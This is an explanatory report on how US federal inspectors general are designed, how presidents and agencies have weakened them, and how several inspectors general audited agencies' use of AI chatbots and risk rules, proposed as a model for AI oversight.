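# US inspectors general as a model for internal watchdogs over AI

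## How a federal inspector general works under the 1978 Act

A federal inspector general (IG) audits and investigates a US government body from within but does not run any of its programs. The IG leads an office of inspector general (OIG), a staff of auditors, investigators and lawyers, and reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. There are 70 such posts, most of them under the Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act). Some writers on AI governance want to copy the office to monitor how agencies use AI, oversee a government AI project or check how AI companies manage risk. Whether a copy would work depends a good deal on which features of the original office make it effective.

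The office of inspector general was created to address a conflict of interest. Before the 1970s, some agencies had audit and investigative units, but these could report to the manager whose programs they examined, so an auditor who found waste might have to report it to the person responsible. Earlier remedies were partial. Congress gave the State Department an "Inspector General and Comptroller" in 1959, and the Kennedy administration set up an inspector general at the Department of Agriculture in 1962.

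The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces the lasting model to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Congressional investigators had found widespread inefficiency and mismanagement in HEW's programs, and weaknesses in the units that should have caught these problems. In January 1976, a House committee recommended that the Secretary put all audits and investigations under one official who reported directly to the Secretary and ran no programs. That official would identify serious problems and any lack of progress in fixing them. Congress wrote the post into law that year, added one at the new Department of Energy in 1977, and created similar posts at 12 more departments and agencies in 1978.

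### The parts of the design

An inspector general's independence, which has no standard definition, comes from several provisions that together make the office hard to control.

Whoever appoints an IG must disregard political party and choose a person of integrity with proven skill in a relevant field, such as accounting, auditing, law or investigations. Almost all IGs serve without a fixed term, and whoever appointed them can generally remove them, subject to rules on notifying Congress. An IG works under the general supervision of the agency head or the head's deputy, and nobody else in the agency. Even the head may not ordinarily stop an IG's audit or investigation.

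The IG has direct access to the agency's records and can subpoena documents and information, interview people under oath, and ask other federal, state and local agencies for help. Since 2002, agents in some offices have also had the power to carry firearms, make arrests without a warrant and execute search warrants. Agency employees can bring complaints of waste, fraud and abuse to the IG, who must protect their identities. The IG also hires the office's staff without the agency's approval and has access to independent legal counsel.

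Each year an IG in the executive branch sends the agency head a budget estimate for the office. The agency head may ask the President for a different amount, and the President may ask Congress for a different amount again, but the President's budget must show the IG's original figure next to the final one. If the IG comments that the final figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, Congress receives that comment too. This process doesn't guarantee the money, but it lets Congress see who tried to cut it. For the larger agencies, Congress also puts the IG's funds in a separate account, which makes it difficult for the agency to divert them later in the year.

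Then there is dual reporting, the duty to keep both the agency head and Congress informed. It takes three main forms:

- Twice a year, by the end of April and October, the IG gives the agency head a report on the office's work, including past recommendations that the agency has not carried out and the savings it may be forgoing. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 days to make it public.
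- When the IG finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the IG reports it to the agency head at once, and the head must pass the report on to Congress within seven days. Officials call this a seven-day letter.
- Audits, inspections and evaluations go on the office's public website within three days of the agency head receiving the final version. Most also appear on oversight.gov, a shared site with a searchable database of open recommendations.

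The first two of these reach Congress through the agency head, whom they may embarrass. The head can add comments to the semiannual report but cannot change either document. This arrangement can cause friction, because an IG needs cooperation from the same officials whose failures are reported to Congress. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act recognized this but judged that the advantages would "far outweigh the potential risks."

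An office uses these powers to conduct audits, inspections and investigations, each under its own professional standards. The IG at the Department of Veterans Affairs has used all three to examine how long veterans wait for care. The office audited waiting times across a regional network of hospitals, inspected access to care at one medical facility, and investigated employees at another who had allegedly manipulated the figures to meet a target. Audits and inspections usually end in recommendations, while investigations look at individuals and can lead to prosecution, repayment or dismissal.

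### What the office cannot do

An IG can recommend action but cannot order it. The agency head decides whether to change a program that an audit shows is failing, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges when an investigation uncovers a crime. The IG's influence comes from publicity and from the interest of Congress, which controls the agency's money.

The ban on stopping an inquiry also has an exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, some agency heads may block an audit or investigation on national security grounds. This matters for anyone who would apply the model to secret work, because it lets the person under scrutiny stop an inquiry in the areas outsiders can see least.

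A third limit follows from the founding idea that the watchdog should not run anything. Since the COVID-19 pandemic, when fraud in relief programs was extensive, both the Biden and second Trump administrations have involved IGs in designing anti-fraud measures. This has clear benefits, since an IG's staff know how people steal from programs and stopping fraud early is cheaper. But an IG who helps design a control may later have to audit it, which would put the IG much closer to the position of the old HEW auditors than Congress intended.

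### Types of inspector general

Only the IGs of the larger agencies have the full powers described so far. In its August 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service sorts the offices as follows.

| Type | Number | Where they work | Who appoints them | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | 33 | Cabinet departments and larger executive agencies | The President, with Senate consent | IG Act |
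| Designated federal entity | 30 | Smaller bodies, such as boards, commissions and government-sponsored enterprises | The head of the body | IG Act |
| Other permanent | 7 | The CIA, the intelligence community as a whole, and five agencies of the legislative branch | The President, with Senate consent, for the two intelligence posts; the agency head for the other five | Separate statutes |
| Special | 0 | One program or problem, sometimes across several agencies | The President, with or without Senate consent | Separate, temporary statutes |

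Half of all IGs are appointed by the head of the body they watch, and most of that half have no separate budget account. In 2009 the general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress from outside the executive branch, argued that auditors are more independent the further the appointing authority is from the body they audit. Others reply that presidential appointment brings politics into the post, and slow confirmations can leave it vacant for long periods.

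An agency's inspector general (IG) can generally examine only that agency, so Congress has sometimes created special IGs to oversee programs that span several. It created one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, with authority over all the federal money involved, because the Defense Department's IG could examine only the military's share. Other special IGs oversaw the 2008 bank rescue and pandemic lending. They all reported quarterly and closed when their task ended. None is now operating, though Congress can create another.

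Congress has substantially amended the IG Act four times. In 1988 it added IG offices in smaller federal bodies and required outside reviewers to check each office's work. In 2008 it created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which coordinates the offices, sets standards and handles complaints against IGs. The 2016 amendments strengthened IGs' access to agency records, which had long been disputed, and let IGs match data across agencies. The 2022 amendments tightened the rules on removing IGs and on who may fill a vacancy.

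### One investigation: the FBI and Carter Page

The Justice Department's office of inspector general (DOJ OIG) used most of these powers and procedures in its inquiry into the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the FBI may wiretap or search an American if a special court finds probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Only the government appears before that court, and the target can rarely contest the order afterwards. The judges therefore rely on the FBI to state the facts accurately and to include those that weaken its case. The court approved the first application against Page in October 2016 and three renewals in 2017, for about 11 months of surveillance in all.

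DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) shows the extent and limits of the office's access. Investigators examined more than one million documents and held over 170 interviews with more than 100 witnesses, including a former FBI director and a former attorney general. Two people outside the department declined to be interviewed, and the office could not compel them to testify. With small exceptions, it did not seek records that other agencies had never shared with the FBI, because those agencies were outside its jurisdiction.

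The investigators found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more. Several of the 17 concerned Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whose reports on Trump and Russia were central to the decision to seek surveillance. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings." Most of it had not been corroborated, and the agent who handled Steele said none of it had been used in a criminal proceeding. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that contradicted key parts of the reports, but the later applications described the source as truthful and cooperative and omitted the contradictions.

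The most striking discovery was that an FBI lawyer had altered an email. Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. This changed how those dealings could be interpreted, but the FBI had left it out of its applications. Before the last renewal, an FBI agent who had to swear to the application asked for a definite answer about the relationship. The lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from the other agency and forwarded it, and the agent signed. When the investigators found the change, they promptly told the Attorney General and the FBI Director, as the IG Act provides, rather than waiting for the final report.

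The office's negative findings are as important, since both political parties had a stake in them. It found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias or improper motivation influenced the decisions to open the investigation and to seek surveillance of Page. It concluded that the FBI had enough information to open the case under the department's own low threshold. It also found no such evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the applications, though it said it had received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. This lack of evidence does not amount to a finding that everyone acted in good faith. The office also declined to guess whether the court would have refused the applications had it known all the facts.

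DOJ OIG (2019) made nine recommendations. Some dealt with gaps in the rules, because the investigators had found that FBI agents could send informants to talk to a presidential candidate's advisers without consulting anyone at the Justice Department.

A single bad case might have been an accident of politics and haste. To find out, the office began an audit of the FBI's "Woods Procedures," an internal fact-check the FBI adopted in 2001 after the court learned of earlier errors. The procedures require an agent to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor to review and sign for it. Auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications from a pool of more than 700.

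Michael Horowitz, the department's IG, warned the FBI before the audit was finished. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the 29 applications and, for three of those, did not know whether a file had ever existed. The other 25 all contained statements that their files did not properly support, about 20 per application on average. The auditors did not select the sample at random, so the rate does not apply exactly to the remaining applications, but problems in all 29 are unlikely to be due to chance.

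The same memorandum also bears on the case for an independent office. FBI and Justice Department reviewers already checked applications each year, and they had recorded about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications they covered in the same eight field offices. They gave the field offices advance notice, so agents had time to gather missing documents. FBI headquarters tracked whether its own lawyers had done their reviews but did not analyze the results together. The inspector general, who had no stake in the procedures, was the first to do so.

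DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives a mixed picture of how serious the errors were. After the warning, the Justice Department told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. The auditors counted another 209 statements that had no support in the file, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. The FBI also inventoried its files for more than 7,000 applications and found at least 183 missing, destroyed or incomplete. The auditors objected when some FBI staff played the problem down, although the small number of material errors could be read as reassuring. They believed any error showed a flaw in a process on which a court with no opposing party has to depend.

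The FBI revised its policies and procedures, effective July 2021, and extended the fact-check to more kinds of applications, including those for business records. The FBI and the Justice Department's National Security Division accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations. DOJ OIG considered five of them settled by the day it published the audit, 21 months after the first report.

### The general record

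Most of what IGs do concerns money. For fiscal year 2024, *Fraud Watchdogs* (Shuppy and Moller, 2025) reports 2,042 audits, inspections and evaluations, 3,675 criminal prosecutions and 1,015 civil actions. The offices received $3.9 billion and identified $71.1 billion in savings, from which CIGIE estimates a return of $18 on each dollar.

That ratio includes savings that agencies may not have achieved. Of the $71.1 billion, only $18.4 billion was money recovered or owed as a result of investigations. The other $52.7 billion, nearly three-quarters, came from audit recommendations, which save nothing until an agency acts on them. The total does not show what share of recommendations agencies carry out, which is what someone designing an AI watchdog would most want to know. The semiannual reports list the recommendations that remain open, but judging the success rate also requires the number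 issued and how long each open one has been waiting.

A broader complaint is that the offices measure the wrong things. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) observe in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* that IGs have usually been judged by arrests, indictments, savings and recoveries, and have therefore looked far more at what fails in government than at what works. Lang is the inspector general of New York State, so the criticism comes partly from within the profession. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies government, gives the example of a job training program, where an auditor can count the people who attend or find out how many of them get a job and keep it. Some IGs do examine results of this kind. In 2018 the Labor Department's IG concluded that Job Corps, a federal training program, could not demonstrate that it had helped participants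 into meaningful jobs related to their training. Offices' reviews of one another do little to encourage such work, because they test whether an office followed professional standards, not whether its work did any good.

The Page inquiry suggests why the habit persists. Horowitz's investigators asked whether the FBI had followed its own rules, and explicitly refused to second-guess judgment calls that the rules allowed. They therefore did not answer the larger question of whether the surveillance was worth doing, but they could check each finding against a written requirement and a document. When the auditors later presented their findings to agents and supervisors in the field offices, the interviewees generally did not contest them. An IG who judges whether an agency's work was worthwhile has to give up some of that protection against dispute, and an IG has much less to check where an agency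 has no written rules.

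## What happens when an agency or a president resists

An IG needs the agency's records, some job security, and money and staff. Since 2010, agencies or presidents have withheld each of these. Congress amended the law in 2016 and 2022 to fix this, but both amendments have protected IGs less in practice than their wording suggests.

### Access to records

The IG Act gave IGs the right to see all of their agency's records, but in 2010 FBI lawyers began to hold some back from the Justice Department's IG. They argued that more specific laws protected grand jury evidence, the contents of court-approved wiretaps, and certain credit information obtained in national security cases. Those laws listed who could see the material and did not mention IGs. The department's leaders then granted permission case by case, so the IG had to ask the people whose department was under review. The IG usually got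 the records, but late.

In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, largely backed the FBI. It concluded that the three laws allowed disclosure to the IG for most reviews but not all, and that the IG Act's general wording did not override those laws. FBI staff could therefore review a file first and decide what the IG was entitled to read.

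In December 2016, Congress amended the Inspector General Act to give IGs timely access to all agency records, whatever other laws say, unless Congress has passed a law that names the IG and limits that access. The amendment settled the legal argument over access, but agencies still hold the records, and an IG can subpoena a contractor or a bank but not a federal agency. If officials refuse a request, the IG reports the refusal to the agency head, who may have ordered it, and to Congress.

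Recent cases show how little an IG can do when an agency withholds information. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its IG's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference", according to *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an investigation by the Washington news site NOTUS. At the Education Department, the acting IG complained to the Secretary about "unreasonable denials and delays" during a review of the department's staff cuts, and lost the post shortly afterwards. The IG's office published its report with a section on what it could not examine. In another review, the department would not even supply an organization chart.

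In the Page inquiry, by contrast, investigators examined more than a million documents. The IGs had the same legal right to see records in all these cases, so the difference was whether the agency's leaders chose to honor it. When leaders don't, an IG can tell the public that records are missing but not what they contain.

### Removal and replacement

The President may remove almost any presidentially appointed IG for any reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President must write to both houses of Congress 30 days in advance, give the "substantive rationale," and disclose any open or completed inquiry into the IG. Agency heads who remove their own IGs must do the same, and where a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing. The Postal Service's IG is much better protected, serving a seven-year term and removable only "for cause," such as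 neglect of duty.

Presidents tested the office's independence early. Ronald Reagan dismissed 16 inspectors general (IGs) when he took office in 1981 and rehired five after Congress objected. George H. W. Bush asked all of them to resign in 1989, then withdrew the request. In 2008 Congress required presidents to give it 30 days' notice before removing an IG. A year later Barack Obama removed the IG of a national service agency. He at first said only that he had lost confidence in the IG, then gave fuller reasons when Congress complained.

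Over six weeks in April and May 2020, President Trump displaced five IGs. Three were acting IGs, who fill a vacancy temporarily. The Senate had confirmed the other two, Michael Atkinson and Steve Linick. Atkinson, the intelligence community's IG, had forwarded the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump told Congress that he had lost confidence in Atkinson and put him on leave for the 30-day notice period, so the notice requirement did not keep him at work. Linick, the State Department's IG, was investigating Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who had asked for Linick's removal and denied that it was retaliation. At the Transportation Department, the new acting IG kept his job running one of the department's agencies.

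The 2022 amendments addressed each of these moves. The President's notice must now include "detailed and case-specific reasons," as quoted by the legal news site Law & Crime. The law also limits when a President can put an IG on leave. When a post falls vacant, a deputy the IG designated takes over automatically. The President may pick someone else, again with 30 days' notice, but that person must have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy. Joe Biden removed the Railroad Retirement Board's IG under these rules in 2024.

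On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired more than a dozen IGs without giving Congress the advance notice the law requires. The IGs received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities," and their agencies cut off their access to buildings and networks. Trump told reporters, "It's a very standard thing to do." Reagan's mass dismissal of IGs gives that claim some support, but it came 27 years before the law required advance notice.

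Published counts of the dismissals differ. Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the Partnership for Public Service, gives "at least 17." The Congressional Research Service counts 18 early in the term, and Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports nearly 20 for all of 2025. None explains the gap, but different cut-off dates probably account for much of it. For instance, the eighteenth may be the IG for foreign aid, whom Trump dismissed in February, a day after that office had warned about the effects of dismantling the aid agency.

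### What the courts have decided

Eight of the dismissed IGs sued to get their jobs back. The Justice Department argued that the notice rule is in a separate sentence from the removal power, "with no grammatical connection between them," as AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reported. On this view, a president can validly remove an IG without giving notice.

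On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the IG Act but refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had fired. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* summarizes her reasoning. A court can order reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later remedy such as back pay cannot make good. If Reyes had reinstated the IGs, Trump could have removed them again 30 days after sending Congress a proper notice. She therefore concluded that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

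The design has a serious weakness. Because the rule only delays a removal, a court can restore very little once a President has ignored it. The month's delay was also largely meant to give Congress time to object, and Congress was not a plaintiff.

The case is still pending. Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional, and she paused the remaining claims until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case. The docket up to July 22, 2026 shows no appeal by either side. That month Reyes told both parties how to proceed toward summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The IGs could still win the back pay they have asked for.

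The related case was *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, whose members could by law be removed only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's argument that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single President, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the President and be removable at will. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the commissioners. The dissenters objected that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that early American views on it varied widely.

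The majority's argument is not a pretext for avoiding scrutiny, because voters can hold a President responsible for the executive branch only if the President controls it, and an IG is a powerful official whom nobody elected. America First Legal, a conservative group, made a similar argument on behalf of a former Transportation Department IG in the IGs' lawsuit.

It is nonetheless unclear how far *Slaughter* affects IGs. Most of them never had for-cause protection, and the notice rule lets a President remove an IG for any reason after telling Congress what it is. The Court also described executive power mainly as action against private parties, through regulations, rulings and lawsuits. Auditing a government program is none of these, though some IGs' agents arrest people. The Court also did not decide whether a President may directly remove "inferior officers," who work under another senior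 official and can be appointed by a department head. The IGs of smaller agencies seem to be inferior officers.

One later decision suggests that some limits will survive. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Furman (2026) held that dismissing an assistant federal prosecutor on the President's constitutional authority alone violated civil service rules and the separation of powers, as Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported. The Attorney General appoints these prosecutors. The ruling does not cover IGs, and higher courts may disagree with it.

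### Vacancies and acting IGs

When Trump took office, 32 percent of the IG posts that need Senate confirmation were vacant. By the time of his 2027 budget proposal, over 70 percent were vacant, according to Piper. Acting IGs run many of these offices.

In 2016 the leaders of CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council, told the Senate that people will inevitably see a permanent IG as more independent than an acting one. An acting IG who wants the permanent job also has a reason not to annoy the people who could grant it. But some of the permanent IGs and staff who answered a GAO survey disagreed, pointing out that acting IGs have the same legal powers, follow the same standards and are usually career staff who value their independence.

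Acting IGs may be just as willing as permanent ones to resist pressure, but a President can replace them more easily. For example, the acting IG at the Education Department took her complaint about access directly to the Secretary, as a permanent IG should, and was soon out of the job. Trump replaced acting IGs at five agencies in 2025, Government Executive reported.

### Money, staff and loyalty

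A government can also weaken IG offices without dismissing anyone. CIGIE gets its money mainly from its member offices, but it cannot spend that money until the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it. In September 2025 OMB decided not to release the money, which shut CIGIE down for more than a month. Oversight.gov, the shared site for IG reports, went offline, as did several offices' own websites and the online forms people use to report fraud. OMB released funds in November. The shutdown saved little money and did a good deal of damage, because an IG's influence depends so heavily on publicity.

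The offices themselves have shrunk. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) used the semiannual reports of IGs in Cabinet departments to compare their output in the first half of fiscal year 2026, from October 2025 to March 2026, with the average for 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports. According to federal personnel data, its staff was 19 percent smaller by the end of May 2026 than in December 2024. The three offices that lost the largest share of their staff, at the Departments of the Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, of 54 to 59 percent.

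These figures count a review of a whole department the same as a review of one building. They are also averages across offices, so a large change at a small office counts as much as one at a large office. A government shutdown took up 43 days, or close to a quarter, of the half-year, which may explain part of the drop in output. It cannot easily explain the loss of staff, which will probably mean fewer reports in later years as well.

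The budget rules in the IG Act have worked better. For 2027 Trump proposed to give the Cabinet departments' IGs 12 percent less on average than they received in 2024. The Transportation Department's IG used the comment procedure to warn that a 13 percent cut would "substantially inhibit" the office. Congress has rejected such cuts before and has not let average funding fall since 2024. Yet the average office lost a tenth of its staff in Trump's first year even though its budget was not cut. Piper notes that an administration can lay people off, pay them to leave or not fill vacancies without a vote in Congress.

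Political loyalty is harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that some offices now have political appointees as managers under the IG, a marked break with past practice. Several new IGs also have close ties to the administration. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became the department's IG. NOTUS reported, based on staff interviews and draft reports, that she had cut passages about the loss of primary care doctors from one report. She also ended the office's early public alerts about urgent problems after the Secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff.

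Mason confirmed she had dropped the alerts, which she called burdensome and of little use. Staff said she had told them the passages on doctors were outside the report's scope. Mason said she passes on the Secretary's concerns but makes the final decisions herself, and that her office remains independent. The White House called Trump's nominees highly qualified.

Staff accounts may be one-sided, and an IG is entitled to edit reports. This entitlement creates a difficulty because the Act protects an IG's decisions from the agency head but does much less when the IG agrees with the agency head. The acting IG at Housing and Urban Development told staff that Congress had meant an IG to be "the strong right arm of the secretary," although under dual reporting the IG is supposed to serve Congress as well.

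### The bill to abolish CIGIE

House Republicans want to go further and abolish CIGIE. The House oversight committee approved their bill shortly before the August 2026 recess. The bill would move the council's work to OMB, the office that had withheld its money. American Oversight, which opposes the bill, reported in *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) that the full House had not scheduled a vote as of September 24.

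The bill's supporters can point to a real failure. GAO found in May 2026 that CIGIE frequently missed requirements when investigating alleged misconduct by IGs, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026). IGs need oversight too, and a committee made up largely of fellow IGs could be suspected of protecting them. But GAO recommended better procedures and more consistent reporting, which CIGIE could adopt without being abolished.

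American Oversight argues that OMB lacks the expertise to train investigators and that the move would invite political interference. CIGIE's chair also defended its members against the White House in January 2025, writing to the President's personnel office that the mass dismissals did not meet the law's requirements. An OMB official is already CIGIE's executive chair, but OMB seems unlikely to write such a letter to the President's own staff.

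### Proposed repairs

The most direct reform would let a President remove an IG only for cause, as House Democrats proposed in a 2020 bill. Under such a rule, the IGs in the 2025 lawsuit would have had a right to keep their jobs, not just a right to a month's notice. Critics have long objected that the rule could protect IGs who perform badly, though defining cause to include poor performance would partly answer this. *Slaughter* is a bigger obstacle, because the Court has just struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could try fixed terms instead, but they would add little protection if a President could still remove an IG at will, and posts could be vacant more often as terms expired.

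CIGIE has repeatedly asked Congress to fund it directly instead of through its members' contributions. Direct funding would give it a steadier income and make its budget easier for Congress to follow, but would not by itself prevent a repeat of autumn 2025, because OMB also controls the release of money that Congress appropriates. A panel of CIGIE's former leaders has recommended changes to the council, which Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, describes as an effort to preserve the IGs' independence. Reform could answer GAO's criticisms and keep the training and shared website out of the White House's control, but it would not protect an IG whom the President wants to dismiss.

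Piper puts more weight on powers Congress already has. Congress could refuse the proposed cuts, check whether agencies spend the money and fill the posts, and make the administration justify any large loss of staff. The Senate could also reject nominees who seem too close to the agency they would oversee. These steps need no new law and raise no constitutional problem, but they depend on a majority willing to confront a president who often belongs to its own party.

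Under these proposals, IGs would have mostly the same trouble getting access to information as they did in 2016. Handing more of the work to GAO, Congress's auditor, would not solve the problem either. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had decided against starting some reviews in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere." Congress could make a modest improvement by extending to every IG a duty that the IGs of the CIA and the intelligence community already have, which is to certify in every semiannual report whether they have had full and direct access to the information they need. Congress would then learn within months which agencies were refusing access, and could make their next budgets depend on the certification.

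## Inspectors general and the government's own use of AI

Federal agencies now have written rules for AI that an IG can check them against. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies to publish an AI strategy, set up a governance board, keep an inventory of their AI uses and decide which of those uses are "high-impact." A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a main basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, for instance on a patient's health. For these uses, the agency must take precautions, such as testing the system before release, assessing its impact in writing and monitoring it after release. OMB also told agencies in the memorandum to drop unnecessary requirements that hold back innovation, so officials can cite it in favor of speed as well as caution.

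In 2026 the IGs for veterans' affairs, the tax system and small business each compared their agency's use of AI with these rules.

### Chatbots in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in appointment notes with a prompt and get back a draft entry for the patient's record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how staff used the chatbots in clinical work and who was watching for mistakes. Inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of the department's health and technology offices.

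VA had no way to measure how much clinicians used the chatbots, so the inspectors examined an app where employees shared prompts. They classed 79 of the 135 prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. VA was already testing another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes. VA had classified the scribe as high-impact and applied the required safeguards, but it had not done so for the chatbots, although staff used them for much the same job. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may end up in a medical record.

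The inspectors also found that VA could not have detected any harm from the chatbots. Its system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in it. The lack of mentions is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and nothing in a patient's record shows that a chatbot drafted it. The AI lead at VA's patient safety center recalled only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office.

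The inspectors relied on error rates from a study of AI-written clinical notes by Asgari and colleagues rather than testing the chatbots themselves. The study found that 1.5 percent of statements were fabricated, and the researchers judged 44 percent of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. These figures show that the risk is real, but not how often VA's chatbots make errors with the prompts its staff write.

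VA OIG warned the department in January, five months before the final report, by publishing *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short memorandum on the risk to patients. VA's AI leaders then gave the patient safety center a seat on an AI committee, and the center made plans to add AI to the error-reporting system. This is some evidence against the view of the department's IG, Cheryl Mason, that the office's early public alerts were of little use.

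The final report recommends that VA define which clinical uses it permits and who oversees them, evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chatbots, and build AI into its monitoring of patient safety. VA accepted the first recommendation "in principle" and the other two outright, with a target date of April 2027. VA could satisfy the second by completing an evaluation without changing anything, though it promises testing and monitoring in its action plan. The two offices that encouraged clinicians to use the chatbots also lead the working group that will write the new guidance.

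### The tax and small business audits

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), looked at how the IRS manages the risks of high-impact AI. The auditors interviewed program managers and data scientists and asked for evidence that staff had checked the data behind the systems. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that one of five use cases had documents describing the checks and the other four had none. IRS managers said their staff had done the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. They may well be right, but without records, neither an auditor nor the next person to take over the system can confirm it.

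TIGTA recommended that the IRS adopt a standard, documented process for checking data and comply fully with OMB's rules on risk. The IRS agreed to both. It said it had already introduced the process and would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was running "as of November 2026." The IRS had therefore started using some of these systems before it finished assessing their risks.

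The IRS uses AI for tasks such as helping to choose which taxpayers to audit, but the public can see only some of these uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March review of the IRS, counted 126 active uses in the agency's inventory as of June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication, so outsiders could read about 61 at most. GAO also found that the inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough people skilled in AI.

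The Small Business Administration (SBA) was further behind. In September 2026, its IG published an advisory on the agency's progress in meeting the federal AI requirements. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the agency had not finished its AI strategy, written a policy on generative AI, convened its governance board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. GAO had already found that SBA published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, listing seven uses that officials said were all at an early stage.

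The inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In January SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for what appears to be the same project, and in July it announced an expansion of its work with the company. The IG considered the pilot high-impact because the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. SBA's managers disagreed. Their best argument is probably that an employee would review each flagged loan, so the AI would not be the main basis for any decision. The strength of that argument depends on how often the employee would overrule the model, which nobody can know without testing.

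SBA agreed to all six of the IG's recommendations, including a process for collecting AI uses and a better process for identifying the high-impact ones. The IG will close the recommendations when SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out. None of the six directly settles how SBA should classify the fraud pilot.

### What these audits can catch

The three IGs found that agencies had left AI uses out of their inventories, lacked risk assessments and test records, and put uses in the wrong risk category. Classification matters most because the other safeguards depend on it. An agency that decides a chatbot is not high-impact does not have to test it, so an auditor has no test results to review.

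All three checked whether the agency had done what the rules require, as the auditors of the FBI's wiretap files did, and none tested how a model behaves. Those auditors could count errors, but an IG who finds that an impact assessment is missing learns only that nobody has looked for a problem, and still doesn't know whether the system is excellent or dangerous.

A fourth audit, TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), came closer to testing. Auditors checked a chatbot that the IRS introduced in 2021 to help people who owe tax. They identified 29 responses that gave too little information and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot did not recognize or answer adequately, and the IRS started fixing these problems during the audit. But this chatbot gives preprogrammed replies, which an auditor can review one by one. VA GPT's output can vary greatly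 with the wording of the prompt, so testing it would mean running many realistic prompts and having clinicians grade the results. That takes skills that IG offices have not traditionally needed.

The same audit shows why an IG should be wary of an agency's own performance data. IRS statistics showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. The IRS had made its live chat service permanent without assessing whether it worked.

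### Inspectors general that use AI

The inspectors who reviewed Copilot Chat at VA also used it in the review. They had it go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses, using standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed. They then checked its output against the originals and took responsibility for the final text. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reported that the inspector general's office also uses AI in its inspections of health facilities.

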